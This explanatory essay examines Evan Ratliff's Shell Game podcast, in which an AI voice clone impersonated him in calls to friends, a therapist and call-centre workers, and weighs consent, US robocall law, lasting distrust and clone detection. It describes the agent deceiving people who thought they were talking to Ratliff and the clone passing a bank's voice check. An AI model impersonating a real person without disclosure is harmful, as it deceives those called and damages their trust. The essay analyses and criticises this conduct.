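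Ratliff was listening because he had to route the audio for a video call himself, and he stopped the agent at that point. He couldn't bear to hear his father describe how he felt "to a bot he thought was me". He came on the line and they talked everything through. No one stepped in like this for his friend in June. His father's openness to a joke made no difference, because the agent was already asking a worried man about his health before anyone could tell him there was a joke.

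While he waited for the operation, Ratliff thought about cloning his father's voice. Companies had begun to sell clones of loved ones, but he could make one himself. Some years earlier he had recorded his father, who grew up in northern Alabama, telling stories from his life, including one about getting a motorcycle at twelve and having to take the deposits to the bank. Ratliff extracted his father's voice from the tapes and prepared the files for ElevenLabs. He admits he did this partly to distract himself.

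His father came through the surgery, and the files were still on Ratliff's computer. Ratliff knew the cloned voice would make a great ending for the podcast, but he held back because of a New York Times article from July 1924. It was about one of the last shopkeepers in the city without a telephone, who had finally given in and got one. "Each of us must have some point of reserve and some refusal," the man told the reporter. Ratliff decided this might be his. His father says "yello" when he calls, and whenever they are together he takes a moment to say he is really glad Ratliff is there. Ratliff didn't need to hear an AI say that, so he flew out to see him.

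Ratliff and his father spent a week together, and his father kept asking about voice agents. Then, without prompting, he asked if Ratliff could make one for him. He wanted to pass on what he had spent years learning and had so far taught only to select groups, and he thought it would be more fun and more recognisable if the teacher sounded like him. Both granddaughters also wanted AI voices of their own, the younger "very badly".

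Ratliff uploaded the files after all. ElevenLabs requires the owner of a voice to read out a sentence before it will make a professional clone, so his father read, "we are fundamentally the same and have the same basic potential". His father noticed that the description of the voice mentioned an older male with an accent from rural Alabama and asked whether the software had detected this or Ratliff had entered it, which he had. His father then used his own Vapi account to create AI Professor Don, which answers questions about last-mile delivery, the final leg of a parcel's journey to the customer.

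Ratliff had the idea of cloning his father's voice to keep it for the family in case his father died, but he decided against it. His father asked for this clone himself and chose what it was for.

The two agents also behaved differently. Ratliff had his agent call Professor Don and ask what it had been like to raise him. Professor Don said that the caller seemed to have mistaken it for someone else. It soon explained, without having to be tricked into it, that it was an AI representation of Dr Don Ratliff, there to help with logistics, and said it was pleased to meet Evan. When Ratliff's agent asked for a more personal conversation, Professor Don said again that it specialised in logistics but offered to listen. Its makers had given it a job that an AI could do openly, whereas Ratliff's agent had to impersonate him.

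### Whether voice agents could help lonely people

John's complaint gave Ratliff a word for something he had been unable to identify. He thought that talking to the agent was "basically like talking to a mirror", however good it was that day and even for people who chose to have fun with it. He told FARSIGHT he hoped that hearing these voices would make listeners want to talk to real people.

Nikhil Gupta of Vapi was more hopeful. In Shell Game's episode about work, the agent asked him which use of voice AI excited him most, and he chose emotional support for people who don't get enough of it. He saw this as an addition to friends and family, and said that during an epidemic of loneliness it was at least something. Ratliff wondered whether the agent had any sense of what loneliness felt like. He thought it didn't, but wasn't sure that this mattered.

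A couple of weeks before the final episode, a start-up called Friend announced an AI device worn around the neck, which its founder described to The Verge as very supportive and validating. Ratliff points out that all of this assumes something human-like to talk to might be better than nobody, and he says John certainly didn't feel that way.

But John did have somebody to talk to. He had called a close friend and got an imitation, so the agent deprived him of a conversation he would otherwise have had. A person who lives alone and knowingly turns on a device to chat with doesn't lose a conversation in this way. John's reaction is a good argument against replacing a friend with a machine without telling anyone, but it doesn't do much to rebut Gupta, who was talking about people with too few friends.

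It counts more against Gupta's other idea, the clone for his mother, because the clone would take calls that he could take himself. The closest comparison in the series is the two calls to Ratliff's daughters, who also knew they were getting a substitute for someone who was away. One said it helped and the other said it was weird, but these were short answers to leading questions, and their father would be back within days.

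Warren's delight doesn't show that Gupta is right either. He was enjoying a prank by an old friend he could ring whenever he liked, and the novelty might have worn off by the tenth call. The people Ratliff called already had him to talk to. Testing Gupta's claim would mean giving voice agents to lonely people, telling them what they are talking to, and comparing them after some months with similar people who had nobody to talk to.

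## Consent, and the distrust that remained

Before a call, Ratliff could have asked people to consent to three things: talking to an AI, being recorded, and being broadcast. He asked most of his friends only for consent to broadcast, and only after the call. In the final episode of Shell Game, he says that most of the people he called didn't realise he was taping, but that he got their permission to use the recordings.

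Ratliff had invited members of the public to ring a number and talk about AI. When a woman named Stephanie rang, his AI agent told her it was recording for a podcast and asked if that was all right. "Yeah, go ahead," she said, but nobody had told her she was talking to an AI. Ratliff's daughters knew they were talking to one, but they were too young to judge what being on a podcast would mean, so their parents decided for them.

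Getting permission afterwards was slow and, Ratliff says, very uncomfortable. On Radiolab, Latif Nasser asked him how much of the time the agent saved had gone on correcting its mistakes. Ratliff guessed on the spot that it was close to 90 percent, including the time he spent apologizing and asking to use the tape. The figure is a poor guide to how much time a voice agent would save anyone else, both because it was a guess and because most people who send an agent to a meeting don't need permission to broadcast the result, though they would still have to apologize and correct mistakes.

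### Ratliff's defence

Ratliff doesn't claim to have followed journalism's normal rules. He told FARSIGHT that reporters are supposed to say they are journalists and where they are from, and then ask their questions. He had instead presented people with something that was supposed to be him, and had told some of them in advance that they would be talking to him.

He compared this with his attempt to disappear in 2009, when he and Wired decided that he could lie to everyone he met for the story. When he later went back to the people involved, he says, they "universally" responded that it was insane but they would be in the story. It isn't clear whether he means the people from 2009, the people in Shell Game or both. He next says that the only person who didn't want their voice in Shell Game was a therapist, so he seems to be claiming near-unanimous agreement for the podcast too.

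In 2009, Ratliff lied about who he was to strangers, most of whom had no reason to care, but in 2024 he used his friends' trust in him to deceive them. They answered because his number came up, and some of them told the agent things they wanted to tell Ratliff.

Permission given after a call settles whether the recording can be broadcast. It may even be better than permission in advance, because people who know how the call went can judge whether they want others to hear it. But it doesn't settle whether they should have had to go through the call. One friend spent his call worrying that Ratliff was having a breakdown. By the time Ratliff could ask his permission, the friend could forgive him, find the call funny or agree to let it be played, but he could no longer refuse the conversation.

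Ratliff's friends were also under some pressure to agree, because the request came from a friend who had already made the recording and was about to launch a show. They may all have been happy to say yes, and several clearly enjoyed themselves, but their agreement is weaker evidence of willingness than it would be from people with nothing to lose by refusing. The one refusal he mentions came from someone who wasn't a friend.

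Ratliff could have warned people without telling them about the voice clone, though he could reasonably reply that any warning would have ruined the experiment. Giovinazzo and the two girls knew what they were talking to, so their calls can't show how it feels to find out. When psychologists deceive the people in their experiments, they usually get them to agree beforehand to take part in something, and explain the deception soon after it ends. Ratliff could similarly have asked his friends in January whether he could play a trick on them at some point that year and record it. Most would probably have said yes, and by June they might have forgotten. Asking would have made some of them quicker to suspect a trick, which would have weakened the experiment, but the friend in June would have had an explanation other than illness.

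He could also have explained himself sooner. He did so at once with Nikhil Gupta of Vapi, the person least likely to be upset.

### The therapist and the call-centre workers

The therapist was a stranger Ratliff found on BetterHelp, a platform that sells therapy by phone, video and text. He calls her Rebecca because she asked him not to use her real name. He paid for her time but did not tell her she would be talking to an AI or that he was recording.

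For the third session, Ratliff appeared on video himself instead of using the agent, with an apology prepared. He was afraid the therapist would be angry, but he found her "just unnerved". She told him it was wild, "like the exploding head emoji". She had noticed little wrong in the first half of the previous session, but after that she became increasingly aware of the strange delivery and the delays. She thought he might be too anxious to speak on the phone, so he was typing his answers and having a bot read them out. She decided to challenge herself and work with this person, and was careful not to say anything that might drive him away from therapy.

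This was a good guess, since the voice was synthetic and was reading out text. She was wrong only about who was writing it. Like the friend in June, she explained the oddities by imagining a person in difficulty, and she responded with extra patience. Her profession made it hard to respond otherwise because, as FARSIGHT's interviewer pointed out to Ratliff, a therapist would not want to accuse a client of being an AI if there was even a one percent chance of being wrong.

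Ratliff apologised again before the session ended, though she didn't seem to need another apology. She told him that if he ever did want therapy, even with somebody else, he should come back to the platform.

Ratliff's two accounts of what she refused don't quite match. In the show, he says he didn't record the third session because she wasn't comfortable with it. In FARSIGHT, he says she asked the producers not to use the follow-up conversation, which suggests there may have been a recording. The show's version is more specific and closer to the event, so it is probably right. In either case, her refusal covered only the apology. Listeners hear her voice in the earlier session, when she believed she was treating a client. Ratliff presumably had her permission for that, since he describes the follow-up as the only thing anyone held back.

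Stephanie had agreed to be recorded at the start of her call, and the therapist refused. Two cases prove little, but the refusal suggests that some of Ratliff's friends might have said no if he had asked them in time.

FARSIGHT also asked Ratliff about a complaint from unnamed reviewers that the show was mean-spirited because it used an AI impostor to trick low-paid customer service workers. He called the criticism valid, but said he mostly heard it from people who had stopped listening after the first episode. He said a worker had spent two minutes with a seemingly difficult customer whose accounts weren't in the system, and had probably taken ten calls that day from real people screaming. He didn't think anyone was harmed and said "I don't feel bad about it."

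Ratliff is probably right about the harm, since a confused customer with a made-up account number is a small nuisance in a call-centre shift. But customers who scream at the staff are a low standard to compare himself with, and the workers had less freedom to hang up than his friends did. The defence also depends on nobody getting hurt, so it can't cover the whole series. By his own account, the call in June caused real distress.

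### What US law required

The agent had asked Giovinazzo whether Ratliff's calls might break the rules on robocalls. Ratliff says in the same episode that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, declared in February 2024 that all robocalls made with AI were "illegal, period".

The FCC had encouraged this reading by announcing the decision in a news release headed "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the headline was attention-grabbing, but the ruling didn't go that far.

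The FCC's decision, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), applies the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 to cloned voices. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the commissioners confirmed that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. Anyone who uses one to call a home or mobile phone therefore needs the prior express consent of the person they are calling, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The caller must also identify whoever is responsible for the call. If the call advertises or sells something, the consent must be in writing and the person must have a way to opt out of further calls.

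An AI robocall is legal if the person called has agreed to it beforehand. Ratliff's summary overstated the law, but it may have described his own situation better than Giovinazzo's opinion that he was probably acting legally. Giovinazzo's main reason was that Ratliff wasn't telemarketing. Under the ruling, callers who aren't telemarketing don't have to get consent in writing or offer an opt-out, but they still need consent. It also doesn't seem to help that Ratliff called people one at a time and clicked the button himself. The ruling counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall, and the FCC refused to make an exception for technology that works like a live agent. It had already decided in an earlier case that the law still covers calls in which a person chooses which recordings to play.

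Giovinazzo was speaking informally and from memory. He also warned that the law makes no allowance for callers who don't know they are breaking it.

Ratliff didn't necessarily break the law. The requirements apply to outgoing calls, so they don't cover the calls that John and others made to him. It's less clear whether they cover his calls to customer service lines, because the ruling is about calls to consumers. He could also argue that friends who gave him their number had agreed to his calls, but the FCC required consent to a call with an artificial voice, and his friends had only ever expected his real one.

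The identification rule would have done little for them, because it requires a caller to name the person responsible for the call but not to disclose that the voice is synthetic. The agent generally announced that it was Evan. In September 2024, the FCC published a proposal to define AI-generated calls and require callers to be more open about them.

The most recent proposal would loosen the rules. In autumn 2026, the FCC (2026) invited comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported on 7 October that a decision could come by the end of the month, and that most robocalls to mobile phones still required consent. A waiver would not have helped Ratliff, whose calls weren't political. But the request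 counts against the idea that he was safe because he had nothing to sell, because it concerns noncommercial calls and the group would hardly need a waiver if those were already exempt.

Explaining its 2024 ruling, the FCC noted that a cloned voice can convince people that someone they care about needs them to do something. Requiring consent lets people refuse such calls, or at least warns them to be careful. Ratliff's friends got that warning only after the calls, and at least one of them then became wary of Ratliff himself.

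### Keegan's doubt

Keegan and Ratliff had a scheduled monthly call. Keegan was out for a run when the agent took one of these calls, and he remarked almost at once that it sounded like a generic AI version of his friend. He was well placed to notice, because he is a therapist who also coaches tech start-up founders, and he and Ratliff had recently talked at length about AI. Ratliff isn't sure whether he had mentioned the project to Keegan.

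The agent told Keegan that he seemed torn between believing this was a normal call with an old buddy and suspecting "something more high tech". Then it asked about the run again. Keegan thought this was clever and almost believable, and decided to play along to see how far it would go. When it asked how he handled the anxiety of juggling everything, he answered seriously that life is a mirror that shows you what work you still have to do. He also wondered what would happen when people's chatbots talked to each other and sent their owners only a summary. The agent called the idea exciting and a bit eerie.

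Keegan's call had been one of the more successful ones. He had spotted the AI, wasn't upset, and had an interesting conversation. But when the real Ratliff spoke to him shortly afterwards, Keegan was cautious, wondering if this was a different, better bot that Ratliff had been holding in reserve.

Ratliff says he checked again a month later. Keegan still felt that the call had made a kind of tear in the fabric of reality, and he wasn't sure anyone could fully repair it. He recalled being about 90 percent sure during the follow-up call that he was talking to the real Ratliff, and said that "10% of uncertainty turns out is a lot of uncertainty". He described a "fundamental distrust" in the background whenever they talked. By his estimate, about two months had passed, and he still thought, "I think this is Evan, not totally sure."

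Keegan's doubt was reasonable. He had recognised one bad imitation, so he knew his friend was willing to send them, and he couldn't rule out a better one. Nothing Ratliff said in his own voice could settle the matter, because a better clone could say it too. Keegan may have been dramatising a little for a friend's podcast, though, and he was still taking Ratliff's calls. The series ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear how long the doubt lasted.

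Nasser had a milder version of the same problem. He says on Radiolab that he was more nervous before interviewing Ratliff than before any interview in years, because he wasn't sure a person would show up. Ratliff kept his camera on because he knew Nasser wouldn't trust him otherwise, but Nasser still spent some time studying the screen. Both men had a particular reason to doubt Ratliff, and neither says he began to doubt other callers. Their reactions are therefore better evidence that the deception made people trust Ratliff less than that it made them trust phone calls less in general.

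Ratliff thinks the doubt could become general. In the last episode, he describes an idea from YouTube engineers, whose software detected fake traffic by looking for abnormal behaviour. They realised that if bots ever outnumbered people, the software would start treating bots as normal and people as suspicious. They called this the inversion. Ratliff suggests that something similar could happen in everyday life as AI agents spread.

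Suspicion can also offend a caller who turns out to be human. Stephanie had told the agent that it sounded a little like an AI, and a minute after the call ended she rang back to say she hoped she hadn't insulted it. Ratliff found this very human, and very nice of her. She was fairly sure she had been talking to a machine, but if she was wrong, she had been rude to a person, and she had no way to find out. People less polite than Stephanie could start treating strangers on the phone as machines.

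### How well people recognise a cloned voice

Shell Game can't show how often a clone deceives people, but controlled experiments can measure part of this. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played real and cloned voices to listeners. When listeners heard a real voice and its clone, they judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When they had to say whether a single voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the clones only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

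Ratliff's friends did much better than the listeners in the experiment, as far as anyone can tell from the calls he chose to play, but the tasks were very different. The listeners heard recordings of people they didn't know and couldn't ask them anything. Ratliff's friends knew how he talked and could have a conversation with the agent, which gave it many more chances to make mistakes. They complained about its eagerness, pauses and repetition, most of which wouldn't show up in a short recording. The experiment is a better guide to whether a clone could fool people in a voicemail than in a phone call.

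The delay, at least, has become easier to fix. In October 2024, OpenAI gave developers access to the speech-to-speech technology that platforms like Vapi had been waiting for. When OpenAI announced the underlying model that May, it reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds, which is within the human range Ratliff gives and well below the 800 milliseconds his agent took at best. OpenAI's figure doesn't include the delay added by a phone connection.

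Faster agents aren't necessarily convincing. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking in February 2026 that even his better clones often gave themselves away very quickly. He had also tried OpenAI's newest model for his AI employees' phone calls and found it "horrible", but had no idea why.

Putting a clone on a phone line now takes Ratliff about 15 minutes, and an instant clone needs only a minute or two of audio. For instant clones, ElevenLabs asks users to tick a box saying that they have the voice owner's consent. Ratliff says many of its competitors have no controls at all. He at least had the owner's consent, since he cloned his own voice. Scammers already copy people's voices, probably from social media, and use them to call relatives and say there has been an arrest or an accident and they need money.

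After the first season, Ratliff also tried his clone on his bank, which identified customers by voice, and it got through. The host suggested that voice identification was basically dead. Ratliff, more cautious, called it an arms race, since banks are probably using AI to detect clones as well. But the bank's system had accepted a voice that many of his friends recognised as fake within a few sentences. The system only checked whether the caller sounded like Ratliff, while his friends could also notice that the clone was far too cheerful and had forgotten what they had just told it.
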